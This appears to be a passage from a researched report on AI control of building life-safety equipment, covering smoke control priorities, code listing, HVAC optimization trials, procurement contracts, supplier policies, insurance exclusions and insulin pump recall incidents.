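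Ventilation and smoke control systems often share equipment. FPAN's *Uniform Guideline for Smoke Control Testing & Recertification* (2025), written for Nevada, distinguishes dedicated smoke control, which is used only in a fire, from non-dedicated smoke control, which uses parts of the ordinary ventilation system. High-rises usually have both, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Integration*. The fans that normally supply fresh air often also supply air during a fire, and the return fans sometimes double as smoke exhaust. An AI model that slows a fan to save electricity may therefore be operating part of the smoke control system.

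### What one smoke detector sets off

Suppose a wastebasket catches fire in an office on the 14th floor of a high-rise and triggers a smoke detector. The Los Angeles Fire Department's *Policy for Sequence of Operations* (2002) sets out what should happen next. Details may have changed since, but few public documents show the logic so clearly.

The alarm appears in the building's fire control room and at a station staffed around the clock. On the 14th floor, sirens and lights start, normal air handling stops, dampers close, doors held open by magnets swing shut, and smoke exhaust starts. Throughout the building, stair doors unlock and fans pressurize the stairwells.

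The response depends on which device raised the alarm:

| Action | Manual alarm box | Room smoke detector | Elevator lobby smoke detector | Elevator shaft detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop air handling and close dampers on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Start smoke exhaust on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlock stair doors and pressurize stairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
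| Recall elevators | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open smoke dampers in the elevator shaft | No | No | No | Yes |

The wastebasket fire triggers elevator recall only when its smoke reaches the lobby. Recall sends the cars to a set floor, where they stay with their doors open until a firefighter takes control with a key. The dispatch program that normally assigns cars to calls, whether learned or conventional, does not control them during recall.

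The fans that keep smoke out of stairwells need precise pressure limits. The International Code Council's *Chapter 9 Fire Protection and Life Safety Systems*, part of the model building code that most US states adapt, sets the pressure difference for one common stairwell design at 25 to 87 pascals. Below that range, smoke can leak in. At 87 pascals, the air presses on a door of 1.9 square meters with about 165 newtons. Someone pushing at the handle has to overcome roughly half of that force, plus the spring that closes the door, which a child might not be able to do.

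### Which command prevails

The 2018 edition of the code gives the firefighters' control panel the highest priority of any control point in the building. Each switch on the panel can be set to on, off or automatic, and other controllers can operate the fan or damper only when the switch is set to automatic. The panel can also override devices that protect the equipment, such as the cutout that stops a fan when a heating coil is about to freeze, because a firefighter may reasonably let a coil freeze to clear smoke from a stairwell. The *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* likewise requires a panel with manual override.

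UL 864, the American product standard for fire alarm control units, ranks the remaining commands. An older manual from the equipment maker Trane, *Chapter 7 Programming*, reproduces the order:

1. Manual commands from the firefighters' panel
2. Manual commands from anywhere else
3. The automatic smoke control sequence
4. Everything used for normal building operation

An AI energy optimizer belongs in the last group, along with the building's ordinary schedules.

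Many building systems implement such a ranking through BACnet, a common communication standard. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* describes 16 slots for each controllable value, with slot 1 for manual life-safety commands. The filled slot with the lowest number sets the value. If a model writes a fan speed of 30% in slot 12, an operator writes 60% in slot 8, and the fire system writes 100% in slot 2, the fan runs at full speed. When the fire system clears its slot, the fan drops to 60%. When the operator clears slot 8, the fan drops to 30%, which the model may have chosen hours earlier under different conditions.

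Whoever sends a command chooses its slot, so the ranking protects the building only if something stops the model from writing to slot 1. The owner can enforce this with a gateway that accepts the model's commands only at one low priority.

According to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat*, the 2025 edition of NFPA 72, the US fire alarm code, also ranks the different kinds of signal that share a system: life safety first, then property protection, then equipment trouble. The panel maker Advanced says its newer panels rank carbon monoxide just below fire.

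Firefighters also have priority in Europe, which has its own product standards. The manufacturer Actulux sells a smoke-vent switch, approved to the international standard ISO 21927-9, that lets firefighters override any other alarm activation, according to its data sheet. One data sheet can't establish what every European country requires. Unlike the American codes, the EU's draft guidelines on the AI Act mention AI that controls fire alarms.

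### Whether the codes leave room for a learned model

American codes require fire alarm and smoke control equipment to be "listed", meaning an independent laboratory has tested it for a stated purpose. The National Fire Protection Association's NFPA 72 applies this to essentially every part of a fire alarm system, according to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor. For smoke control, the committee text for the 2024 edition of NFPA 92 (NFPA 2023) requires control systems to be listed to UL 864. The laboratory checks, among other things, how the equipment ranks signals and how its software is programmed.

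A listing can be tied to particular software. Johnson Controls' *UL 864 10th Edition UUKL and ORD C100 13UUKLC Smoke Control Listing* names release 8.1 of the company's building management system and specific releases of the configuration tools. A supplier that retrained a model inside such a product every month would presumably need the laboratory to accept each version. A listing can also limit control directly. Under Siemens' *Compliance Notice for UL Norms*, one configuration may send up to 50,000 data points to the company's cloud service, but "for view only", so an AI model in the cloud could advise on the fire system but not operate it.

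Local officials check the finished building as well. The Orange County Fire Authority's *Smoke Control Systems* (2026) describes the process in a large part of southern California. A licensed engineer signs a report that includes the sequence of operation, a separate agency inspects and tests the system, and the fire authority then runs its own acceptance test. The authority also wants the firefighters' panel kept "as simple as possible".

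None of these provisions mentions learned models, but one required test would be very hard for them to pass. The model building code requires inspectors to trigger one detector in each smoke zone and verify that every other detector in the zone causes the same sequence. A learned model that chose the best fans for each fire would, by design, sometimes produce a different sequence. It might clear smoke better than the fixed rules, but the owner would have to persuade the local fire official to accept another way of proving that it works.

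NFPA 72 comes closest to requiring a person. Its 2025 edition says that only the supervising station, the remote office that receives a building's signals, may acknowledge them. *Inside the 2025 Edition of NFPA 72, Part 5* (Security Sales & Integration, 2025) interprets this as requiring a human and concludes that the code isn't ready for AI to take over completely. But the rule, as quoted there, names the station and not a person, so a monitoring company could argue that its software satisfies the rule. *What you need to know about the 2025 edition of NFPA 72* (Consulting-Specifying Engineer) says most jurisdictions won't apply the 2025 edition for some time, so the dispute may not arise soon.

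### Where AI operates heating, cooling and elevators

The most informative recent trial took place in a federal courthouse in Las Vegas, where the US General Services Administration (GSA), the government's landlord, and a national laboratory tested software from Nantum AI. GSA's *GEB Software with Supervisory Control* (2026) reports that machine learning predicted the building's peak electricity demand. The software then followed conventional rules, which the project team had agreed on, to reduce the load in stages without a person approving each step. It cooled the building early, then let the supply air get warmer, then slowed the fans.

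The building used 4.3% less energy than its 2021 baseline, which may reflect unusual occupancy during the pandemic. In response to three simulated requests from the utility, the software cut electrical demand by an average of 8%. But temperatures drifted too far from comfortable levels. Early in the trial, the software also set the air pressure in the ducts so low that airflow fell and people complained of mugginess. Staff had to override the software. The pressure problem was solved by the end of the trial, but the maintenance team still asked for the software to be disabled. GSA concluded that courtrooms were a poor fit and that the first generation of such systems probably needs a human in the loop.

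This is good evidence because the customer ran the test, although the vendor supplied the measurement technology. It also shows that staff can withdraw a permission for reasons unrelated to safety.

Average savings elsewhere look better. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 104 papers on field tests of advanced heating and cooling control. The reviewers judged that 71% used methods that could give unreliable results. Across the rest, cost savings averaged 13% in commercial buildings and 16% in homes. Many of these controllers plan ahead with a building model that engineers wrote, so the figures don't measure learned models alone. Only 13 of the 104 papers discussed what the systems cost to install and run.

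One common flaw is to control a few rooms and ignore the rooms next door. If a model lets a conference room cool down, heat leaks in through the walls and the neighboring rooms need more heating. With steady energy prices, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, show that

overestimate ÷ true savings = heat flow to neighboring rooms per degree ÷ heat flow to outdoors per degree

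In the simulated example, the first flow is 90 watts per degree and the second is 45, so the reported savings should be about three times the true ones. Over five cold days, the controlled room appeared to save $1.83, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the actual saving was $0.62. For a room with no outside wall, none of the reported saving is real. Of the 80 papers on commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of a building, and none of those corrected for this error.

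Tests of controllers that learn by trial and error are rarer. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies tested a controller in a real building. It also describes a test in which Silvestri and colleagues let a learned controller run a building that heats and cools through its concrete slabs. Over two months of cooling, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller and used no more energy. Concrete changes temperature slowly, which gives staff time to catch a mistake.

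A learned controller can also be built to return control to the conventional rules whenever it has no safe action available. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that the AI did this in the trials with Trane at a university and a commercial complex.

Elevator dispatch is an older use of AI. In 1996 Crites and Barto trained a model to dispatch four elevators in a simulated ten-story building, and passengers waited less than they did under the conventional rules used for comparison. Independent measurements of such systems in occupied buildings are hard to find. Dispatch is fairly safe for AI to control because a separate mechanism stops a car from moving with its doors open, and bad decisions mostly lead to crowding in the lobby.

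Vendors now promise more autonomy. In November, Honeywell announced products for "more intelligent, autonomous operations" and fire detection meant to produce fewer nuisance alarms (Eco News' *Honeywell Technologies unveils new EBI, fire and life safety and security innovations* (2026)).

### Cameras that look for fire

A camera can pick up flames across an atrium long before smoke reaches the ceiling. NYU Tandon's *Intelligent Fire Detection Technology Enhances Building Safety* describes an AI system that checks ordinary security video for fire and smoke. The system identified fires with 80.6% accuracy and took 0.016 seconds per image.

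At that speed, a model checks 5.4 million images a day from a single camera. If it wrongly detected fire in one image in a million, it would raise about five false alarms a day. The NYU system reduces false detections by tracking how a suspected fire develops over time. An owner can use such a system today to alert a guard, who looks at the picture and decides what to do.

A camera may trigger a building's fire alarm directly only if it is approved as a fire detector. FM Approvals' *Video Image Fire and Smoke Detectors* explains that approved models may connect straight to fire alarm circuits. Testers check which fuels the detector recognizes, what fools it, its field of view and its range. Waters's *Teledyne FLIR thermal imaging cameras awarded UL2684 listing* reports that two Teledyne thermal cameras have been listed under UL's comparable standard, *Video and Thermal Image Detectors for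 Fire Alarm Systems* (2024). A thermal camera can work with a simple temperature limit, so these listings don't prove that a learned model is already triggering alarms. But a learned model can more easily pass tests of what a detector can see than a test that requires the same sequence every time.

Equipment has to be listed for the purpose it serves, so approval to sound an alarm doesn't cover releasing a suppression gas. The designer could also require a conventional detector to confirm the fire before any gas flows.

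During an evacuation, a model that counts people on camera could show the fire commander that the east stair is crowded. If it announced a different route by itself, it might send people toward a stair that fills with smoke two minutes later. The announcement would also have to go through the building's emergency voice system, which is listed fire equipment.

### How saving energy can become a safety matter

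Some city codes forbid energy-management controls from turning off or overriding life-safety equipment. That prevents the two from conflicting directly during a fire, but an optimizer can do damage before a fire starts.

Smoke detectors inside ducts depend on moving air to bring smoke to them. Where applicable, the model building code requires inspectors to verify airflow at detectors under minimum and maximum conditions. If an AI model later runs the fans more slowly than the tested minimum, a detector may respond late, even though nobody has changed the fire system. An AI model that opens and closes a damper shared with the fire system a hundred times a day could also wear it out. The damper might then not move when the fire system commands it to, even though that command has priority.

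Hospital rooms have less margin. The American ventilation standard for hospitals, ASHRAE 170, calls for 12 air changes an hour in an isolation room for airborne infections and 20 in an operating room. An isolation room must draw air in from the corridor, to keep germs inside, while an operating room must push air out. If the air mixes well, the share of airborne particles left after *t* hours at *n* air changes an hour is

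*e*^(−*nt*)

At 12 air changes per hour, 1% of the airborne contaminants in a patient's room remain after 23 minutes. If a model halves the airflow because the patient has left, 10% remain after the same time, and a cleaner who relies on the usual waiting time would enter too early.

The model can cause harm without sending any command to the room. Suppose the room receives 400 cubic meters of supply air an hour and loses 500 through an exhaust fan that serves the whole wing, with the other 100 coming in from the corridor. If the model slows the fan and the room's exhaust drops to 375, air flows out into the corridor instead. The same kind of change made the Las Vegas courthouse muggy. The room's own controller could restore the inward flow by cutting the supply to 275, but the room would then get only nine air changes an hour.

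ASHRAE 170 lets hospitals reduce airflow in an unoccupied operating room if the pressure stays correct and full airflow resumes when the room is occupied again. A model could learn the surgical schedule and save a good deal of energy this way. It shouldn't rely on the schedule alone, because emergency surgeries aren't on it. A switch that staff press on entering, wired to restore full airflow regardless of the model's commands, would be safer.

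In a parking garage, the temptation is large because a fan's power use falls with roughly the cube of its speed. Half speed takes an eighth of the power but moves only half the air, so carbon monoxide from the cars eventually reaches twice the concentration. A sensible rule is

fan speed = the higher of the model's choice and the speed the gas sensors call for

The model can then start the fans before the evening rush but can't keep them from running. If a sensor fails, the controller should run the fans at full speed. Some owners also want to use the garage exhaust for smoke control, which would mean the energy optimizer and the fire system use the same fans. In San Jose, this requires advance approval from the building and fire departments, according to the San Jose Fire Department.

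Doors are the hardest of these cases because security can conflict with escape. A model that detects an intruder might lock a corridor, but people inside must still be able to get out. An owner can let the model control who enters, as long as nobody needs its approval to leave. The Los Angeles sequence unlocks every stair door in the building, so a false fire alarm from a camera that mistakes steam for smoke could open secured floors to anyone in the stairwell. A security manager might then want a second model to confirm each alarm before the doors unlock, which would delay escape from a real fire.

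Model fire-code amendments from the North Central Texas Council of Governments require a permit to install or modify electronic access control, but not to maintain it. They don't specify whether a software update counts as modification or maintenance. If a vendor's new AI model changes when doors lock, the owner would be wise to treat the update as a modification and have the exits tested again.

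## Purchase contracts, supplier terms and insurance

An owner can retest the exits after a software update only if the vendor announces it. Deployers often get AI inside equipment they bought for another reason, and the supplier can usually still change the AI after the sale. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They expect more devices to use AI to modify how equipment is controlled.

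Suppose a hospital replaces a chiller. The new chiller's controller contains a learned model that adjusts the water temperature to save electricity, and the factory ships it with the model switched on. Even if the hospital's policy is that AI may only recommend, the model controls the cooling from the first day. The best time to prevent this is when the purchasing department negotiates the contract, because once the hospital has paid, the supplier has little reason to change its software for one customer.

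### Knowing what the AI does and turning it off

The agencies advise buyers to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to give explicit details of AI features. They also advise buyers to request a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components, and to ask where the supplier hosts its models. These steps would reveal that the chiller contains a model, but perhaps not what the model can do. A supplier could truthfully disclose "adaptive optimization" without listing the setpoints the feature changes. The hospital learns more if the contract requires a list of every command the model can send.

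A supplier might also argue that its product isn't AI, and a broad definition in the contract helps counter that. Rhode Island Energy's *Professional Services Agreement* (2025), a utility's draft contract with a consultant, defines AI technology to include machine learning models as well as generative AI. A similar definition in the hospital's contract would cover the chiller's machine learning model even if the supplier marketed it as "advanced control".

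The agencies also want contracts to keep the operator in control and to specify when the operator can disable or enable AI features. A right to disable the model does little for the hospital if the chiller then runs badly, loses its warranty or turns the model back on at the next update. The hospital therefore needs the supplier to promise a conventional mode with a stated cooling capacity, and to keep the warranty valid in that mode. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) require a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. For a chiller that cools operating rooms, the contract would have to define that state as continued cooling.

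### Notice of unsafe advice

The agencies recommend that a supplier tell customers if it finds any sign that its AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This is in addition to ordinary reports of security vulnerabilities.

*Model Procurement Contract Language Addressing Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk* (2026) is a template from the Edison Electric Institute (EEI), which represents US investor-owned electric companies. It requires suppliers to report vulnerabilities within 30 days of learning of them, but it defines a vulnerability as a weakness that could lead to a security incident, such as a data leak or a compromised product. A model that recommends opening the wrong breaker on hot days, with no attacker involved, probably doesn't fit that definition. The supplier could learn of the error from one utility and have no duty under this clause to warn the others.

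The agencies' broader version also has a gap. It applies only after the supplier discovers a problem, so a supplier that never collects reports of bad advice has nothing to disclose. A buyer can partly close this gap by requiring the supplier to record harmful errors at all its customers and share them without naming the customer.

### Operation without the vendor's cloud

Buyers should also ask whether a product can run on their premises, or at least without a continuous connection to the internet or the supplier's cloud. If it can't, a broken cable or the supplier's bankruptcy could stop the model that runs a chiller.

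A supplier can say its chiller works offline and still leave the hospital dependent on it. The chiller might run offline for 30 days and then stop optimizing because it can't renew its license. The hospital could test for this before accepting the machine by disconnecting it and moving its clock forward. EEI's template requires AI that handles a utility's data to be located in the United States, which helps protect the data but doesn't prevent a lost connection.

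### Control over model updates

The agencies' list of contract terms for suppliers doesn't include testing a new model version before it goes live. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget director's memo on federal purchasing, does encourage federal agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the supplier deploys it. The supplier can instead return to the previous version if the new one falls short. The memo is weaker on notice, since agencies only "should consider" requiring suppliers to announce new AI features in advance.

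EEI's template requires a supplier to give 180 days' notice before changing the list of countries where it maintains a product, but sets no comparable notice period for replacing a model. The supplier must list the AI it uses and update the list every year or "as material changes dictate", so in practice the supplier is the first to judge which changes are material.

The template also requires a supplier to pause its AI immediately if someone has changed the underlying algorithms without authorization. This is a sensible response to tampering, but a faulty update that the supplier approved would not trigger the pause. Pausing could also be dangerous if the AI were running equipment, because the AI clauses don't require a fallback to take over.

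The Commission's clauses require the supplier to reassess the system after making a "substantial modification". The definition excludes changes that the supplier planned for in its first assessment. A supplier that declares at the start that it will retrain the chiller's model every month might therefore never have to repeat the assessment.

If a supplier delivers a security fix and a new model in one package, the hospital must either run a model it hasn't tested or leave a known weakness open while it tests. The contract can prevent this by requiring the supplier to deliver them separately.

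### Logs and tests

After an accident, the hospital will want to know whether the model, an operator or the conventional controller raised the water temperature. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. The Commission's clauses require the system to record events automatically, and the supplier to keep the logs it controls until the contract ends and then hand them over. Real-time access for the buyer is optional, and a hospital that didn't choose it would have to request the logs from a supplier that may be at fault.

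The Commission's clauses also let a buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays for the auditor, plus a reasonable fee for the supplier's costs unless the audit finds a breach. A large city can afford this more easily than a small hospital.

Under Vought's memo, federal agencies must use their own data for independent evaluations of a model, and the supplier should not have access to that data. The chiller's buyer could do the same with records of past heat waves and equipment failures. If the supplier had seen those cases, it could have tuned the model to pass.

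### Human approval and liability

CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend a human in the loop as an operating practice, but they don't include it in their advice on supplier contracts. The Commission's clauses include an optional one that obliges the supplier to implement the oversight measures the buyer lists in an annex, which the template leaves blank. The hospital could use the annex to require the duty engineer's approval before the model raises the water temperature above 9 °C.

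A contract that requires only "human approval" would give the buyer less protection. The supplier could argue that someone approved the whole summer's operating plan in May, or that its own technician approves changes from a remote office. The annex should name the commands that need approval and the people who may give it, and state what the chiller does if nobody answers an approval request.

Both templates provide compensation for some AI-related claims, but mainly for infringed rights rather than physical harm. The Commission's clauses make the supplier cover claims over intellectual property, data protection and similar rights. The indemnity in EEI's AI section covers alleged infringement of other companies' rights. Neither specifically covers injury to a patient caused by an overheated operating room, so that claim would depend on the rest of the contract and on ordinary liability law.

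Many software contracts cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer has paid. If a hospital paid $200,000 and an accident cost $10 million, such a cap would leave the hospital with 98% of the loss. A supplier might accept a higher cap if the hospital agrees not to connect the model to certain equipment, in which case the contract would limit what the model may control.

### Which published terms restrict what AI may operate

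The Commission's clauses follow the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. A public water company that includes the clauses in a contract now can get similar protection about a year before the Act's duties apply. The clauses are voluntary, and the Commission describes them as a working document that doesn't represent its official position.

The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* also includes a light version for other systems. The Oregon State Bar explains that this version is meant for AI that isn't legally high-risk but could still endanger health, safety or rights. A pump optimizer that falls just outside the Act could fit that description. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticizes the 2025 revision as minor and finds that the official commentary gives buyers little help in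 applying the clauses.

Vought's memo binds most US federal agencies. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued since about September 30, 2025, and to extensions of older contracts after that date. Contracts must ensure compliance with the government's minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI whose output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect human life or critical infrastructure. Those practices require suitable human oversight but allow for safety mechanisms that must act before anyone could approve the action.

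The memo exempts common commercial products with embedded AI. To qualify, a product should be widely available to the public and have substantial uses other than AI. An ordinary thermostat with a learning function would probably be exempt, while a control system customized for a federal hospital would not. The chiller is harder to classify because anyone can buy one, but few people outside large organizations do.

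GSA, which tested AI in the Las Vegas courthouse, has proposed an AI clause for federal contracts. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) reports that the first draft, from March 2026, covered change management and would have overridden sellers' own terms on AI. GSA narrowed the clause after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the June version covers only large language models that process government data. It exempts models incidental to the main purchase and lets suppliers withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets. The clause would not cover a learned chiller controller, which isn't a language model. GSA (2026) published the June version to gather comments before deciding on further action, such as formal rulemaking.

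The AI section of EEI's template bars the supplier from using AI in its AI services without the utility's prior written consent. A utility could limit its consent to advisory systems, but the template doesn't suggest this. Its AI clauses mostly protect data and intellectual property, and they include no right to disable a model.

EEI wrote the template to help utilities comply with CIP-013, NERC's standard on security risks from suppliers. The standard requires a plan for managing those risks, but NERC acknowledges, in explanatory material quoted in the template, that obtaining specific controls in a contract "may not be feasible". A small utility can therefore still comply if it asks for a protection, is refused and buys the product anyway.

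| Text | Status | Main requirements | Limit on what AI may operate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Commission, high-risk clauses | Voluntary template | Override and stop functions, logs, audits | Only if the buyer adds one |
| Vought | Binding on most federal agencies | Testing, monitoring, risk practices for high-impact AI | No general limit |
| GSA, June 2026 clause | Proposal | Data protection and documentation for language models | None |
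| EEI | Voluntary template | Disclosure, consent, data protection | Only if the utility makes it a condition of consent |

The Rhode Island contract comes from a real utility, but it is weak evidence about control equipment because it covers a review of billing systems. The utility must clear the contractor's personnel before they use its systems and can revoke their access, but the contract defines personnel as employees. If a contractor used an AI agent to log in, the utility would have to argue that the rules for employees also covered the agent, a question that would also matter in a control room.

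### What suppliers forbid or disclaim

Suppliers' terms can also limit automation. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, bar customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas that include critical infrastructure, medical care and the safety components of products. This is closer to a real limit on what AI may control than anything in the buyers' templates, although the policy doesn't define how thorough the review must be.

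Anthropic's September 2025 policy forbids using its models to disrupt power grids or water plants. It also requires professional review in high-risk fields such as health care, but this requirement applies only to services for consumers, not to dealings between businesses. It would probably not cover a utility that used a model to help run its own pumps.

Google Cloud's standard terms have long barred customers from using its services where a failure could be expected to cause death or injury, such as in life support or nuclear facilities. Nvidia warns in many of its product documents that the products aren't designed or warranted for uses in which a failure could injure someone, and that customers who use them that way do so at their own risk. This mainly moves the cost of an accident to the customer, rather than prohibiting the use as Google does. Suppliers also sell some products for industrial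 or medical use under separate terms, so a buyer has to check the terms for the exact product.

A hospital may never see these terms. Suppose the chiller's manufacturer added another company's language model and ran it on a third company's cloud. The manufacturer accepted both companies' terms, but the hospital signed only the purchase contract. If the model's developer decided that controlling a hospital's cooling broke its policy, it could suspend the manufacturer's account, and the hospital would lose the model even though it had broken no agreement. The hospital can ask the manufacturer to pass on all such restrictions and confirm in writing that the planned use is allowed.

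The effect of a supplier's usage policy also depends on the buyer's bargaining power. GSA's first draft clause would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the draft followed the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", which had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models. GSA's revised clause limits the license to the purposes in the contract. A single hospital has much less power than the government to change a developer's terms, so a supplier's restriction is more likely to hold against a small deployer.

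### How insurers treat harm caused by AI

Commercial general liability insurance pays when a business injures other people or damages their property. Most policies have so far not mentioned AI, and may cover harm it causes because they don't exclude it. But in January 2026, Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI.

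Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's description of each:

| Form | What it removes for generative AI |
| --- | --- |
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under products and completed operations coverage |

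The first form could leave the hospital uninsured for a visitor's injury. The second mainly concerns harm such as defamation and leaves coverage for physical injury in place. The third matters to the chiller's manufacturer and, indirectly, to the hospital. If the manufacturer has promised to pay for accidents but its own policy excludes them, the hospital can recover only what the manufacturer can afford to pay itself. The hospital should therefore ask to see the manufacturer's exclusions as well as its certificate of insurance.

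Whether these exclusions apply depends on the type of AI. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from Big "I", the US association of independent insurance agents, distinguishes generative AI, which creates content such as text or code, from AI that processes data and makes decisions. A learned model that calculates a water temperature probably belongs in the second group, so the hospital might still be insured if the model ran the chiller by itself. If a chatbot gave an engineer bad advice and she followed it, the exclusion could cover a resulting injury, even though the AI controlled nothing. Both cases would depend on the exact wording of the policy.

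Having a person approve an AI system's actions may not preserve coverage, because Verisk's description of the three forms includes no exception for approved actions.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion, for policies that cover company directors, professional errors and the managers of benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion applies to liability for any use or development of AI, including a company's AI policies and procedures. An engineering firm with this exclusion might be uninsured if it set a learned controller's limits badly.

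Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that insurers are increasingly asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms. She expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers will cover the risk for a higher premium, because broad exclusions make policies less attractive. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the forms, argued that without exclusions, underwriters might refuse some customers. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers intend to use the exclusions.

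The law firm Fenwick compares the change in AI coverage to the history of cyber insurance. Ordinary policies covered cyberattacks by default until insurers excluded them and began selling separate coverage. If AI follows the same path, deployers may eventually be able to insure a learned controller, but insurers have little experience on which to base a price. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related lawsuits rose 978% from 2021 to 2025. Most AI lawsuits so far have concerned issues such as intellectual property, privacy and discrimination, so they provide little evidence of how often a model will cause physical damage, such as flooding a pumping station.

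An insurer could make coverage of closed-loop control conditional on technical safeguards, such as a separate interlock or a tested fallback. Property insurers already do something similar for fire protection, and one of them owns FM Approvals, which tests fire-detecting cameras. Neither the ISO forms, as Verisk describes them, nor Berkley's exclusion sets such conditions. An underwriter may still ask about autonomous control before quoting a price, and a deployer that answers "advisory only" would need to tell the insurer if a later update allowed the model to act.

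## Known incidents

None of the incidents below is a confirmed case of a learned model injuring someone by operating life-safety equipment. But there are only about a dozen incidents, mostly from medicine and computing, so they are weak evidence that such injuries are rare in substations, water plants or buildings.

Incidents can be sorted into four groups by the role AI played. In the first, an AI model acted and caused harm. In the second, a model gave bad advice and a person followed it. In the third, conventional automation failed and no learned model was involved. In the fourth, people suspect AI but have no evidence. Restricting what models may operate would prevent only incidents in the first group.

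### Insulin pumps that gave the wrong dose or stopped

Of these incidents, insulin pump failures injured the most people. According to *Closed-loop therapy*, a review of automated insulin systems, the pumps' algorithms usually rely on conventional control methods, such as planning ahead with a mathematical model or correcting according to the size of the error. The pumps are still informative because they are already allowed to act alone, and deployers are considering giving learned models the same permission.

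Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the Control-IQ system, has recalled pumps for four different software or detection faults:

| Fault | Effect | Pumps affected | Serious injuries reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread glucose trend after a gap in sensor data | Too much or too little insulin | 148 | Not stated |
| Defect with one model of sensor | Unexpected automatic dose | 122,958 | Not stated |
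| False detection of a motor failure | Insulin stops | Not stated | 4 |
| False detection of a blockage | Insulin stops | Not stated | 1,248 |

The first recall began in February 2025. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), when the glucose sensor lost its connection and left a gap in the readings, the software filled the gap incorrectly and got the trend wrong if glucose was above 255 milligrams per deciliter at either end. That record covers 63 pumps, and FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025) covers 85 of another model.

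Suppose a user's glucose is heading for 150, but the pump predicts 260. If one unit of insulin lowers her glucose by 40, the rough formula for Control-IQ gives a correction of 2.25 units instead of 0.6. That would lower her glucose to about 60, and doctors usually consider anything below 70 low. Control-IQ gives only 60% of the full correction, but that isn't enough to offset such a large error.

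Only the user could step in, and she would have had to notice a mistake by a device meant to spare her constant checking. Tandem phoned customers on February 28 and emailed them on March 11. It told them to turn off the automatic adjustment and keep using the pump, which would then deliver insulin on a preset schedule. The schedule was already in the pump, so this fallback was available at once.

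The second recall, in August 2025, was much larger. RegDataLab (2025), which republishes FDA records, lists it as Class II, a less serious class than the February recall's. The FDA assigns classes by how likely and how severe the harm to a patient is, not by how many patients are exposed. If each pump in the August recall had a one-in-10,000 chance of seriously injuring its user, about 12 people would be seriously injured. For the February recall to injure as many, each pump would need about an 8% chance of doing so.

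In the other two recalls, the pumps stopped when they should have kept running. According to the FDA, software in Mobi pumps wrongly detected a motor failure. MedTech Dive reported that insulin delivery then stopped and that Tandem told customers to install a software update.

According to Newsroom America's *FDA: Tandem Diabetes Recalls Tandem Mobi Insulin Pumps* (2026), some Tandem Mobi insulin pumps falsely detected a blockage, sounded an alarm and suspended insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and resumed delivery. By October 28, 2026, Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the problem. The company is withdrawing certain pumps and has sent new instructions to users of the rest.

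In both recalls, the harm came from a protective check, so the dosing algorithm could have been working perfectly. A person with type 1 diabetes can become dangerously ill within hours if her insulin stops. She can restart the pump only if she is awake and hears the alarm, and after several false alarms she may respond more slowly to a real one. A deployer that adds interlocks to a learned model therefore has to count how often both the model and the interlocks act wrongly.

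Clinical trials are a better test of automatic dosing than injury counts, because they have a comparison group. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents*, an analysis that pools trials, counted eight cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by too little insulin, among 519 young people. Seven of the eight were using automated delivery, and the pooled rate was about twice as high with automated delivery as without it. But *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a more recent review, found that researchers consistently traced such cases to failed infusion sets, which carry the insulin into the body, or to people not using the device as intended. Automating the dose doesn't remove the risk that the infusion set will fail to deliver it, and may give people less reason to check.

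### Wrong advice from medical AI

It is harder to show that a model's bad advice injured someone, because a person made the final decision. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 943 reports linked to devices that use AI, drawn from the FDA's adverse event database for 2010 to 2023.

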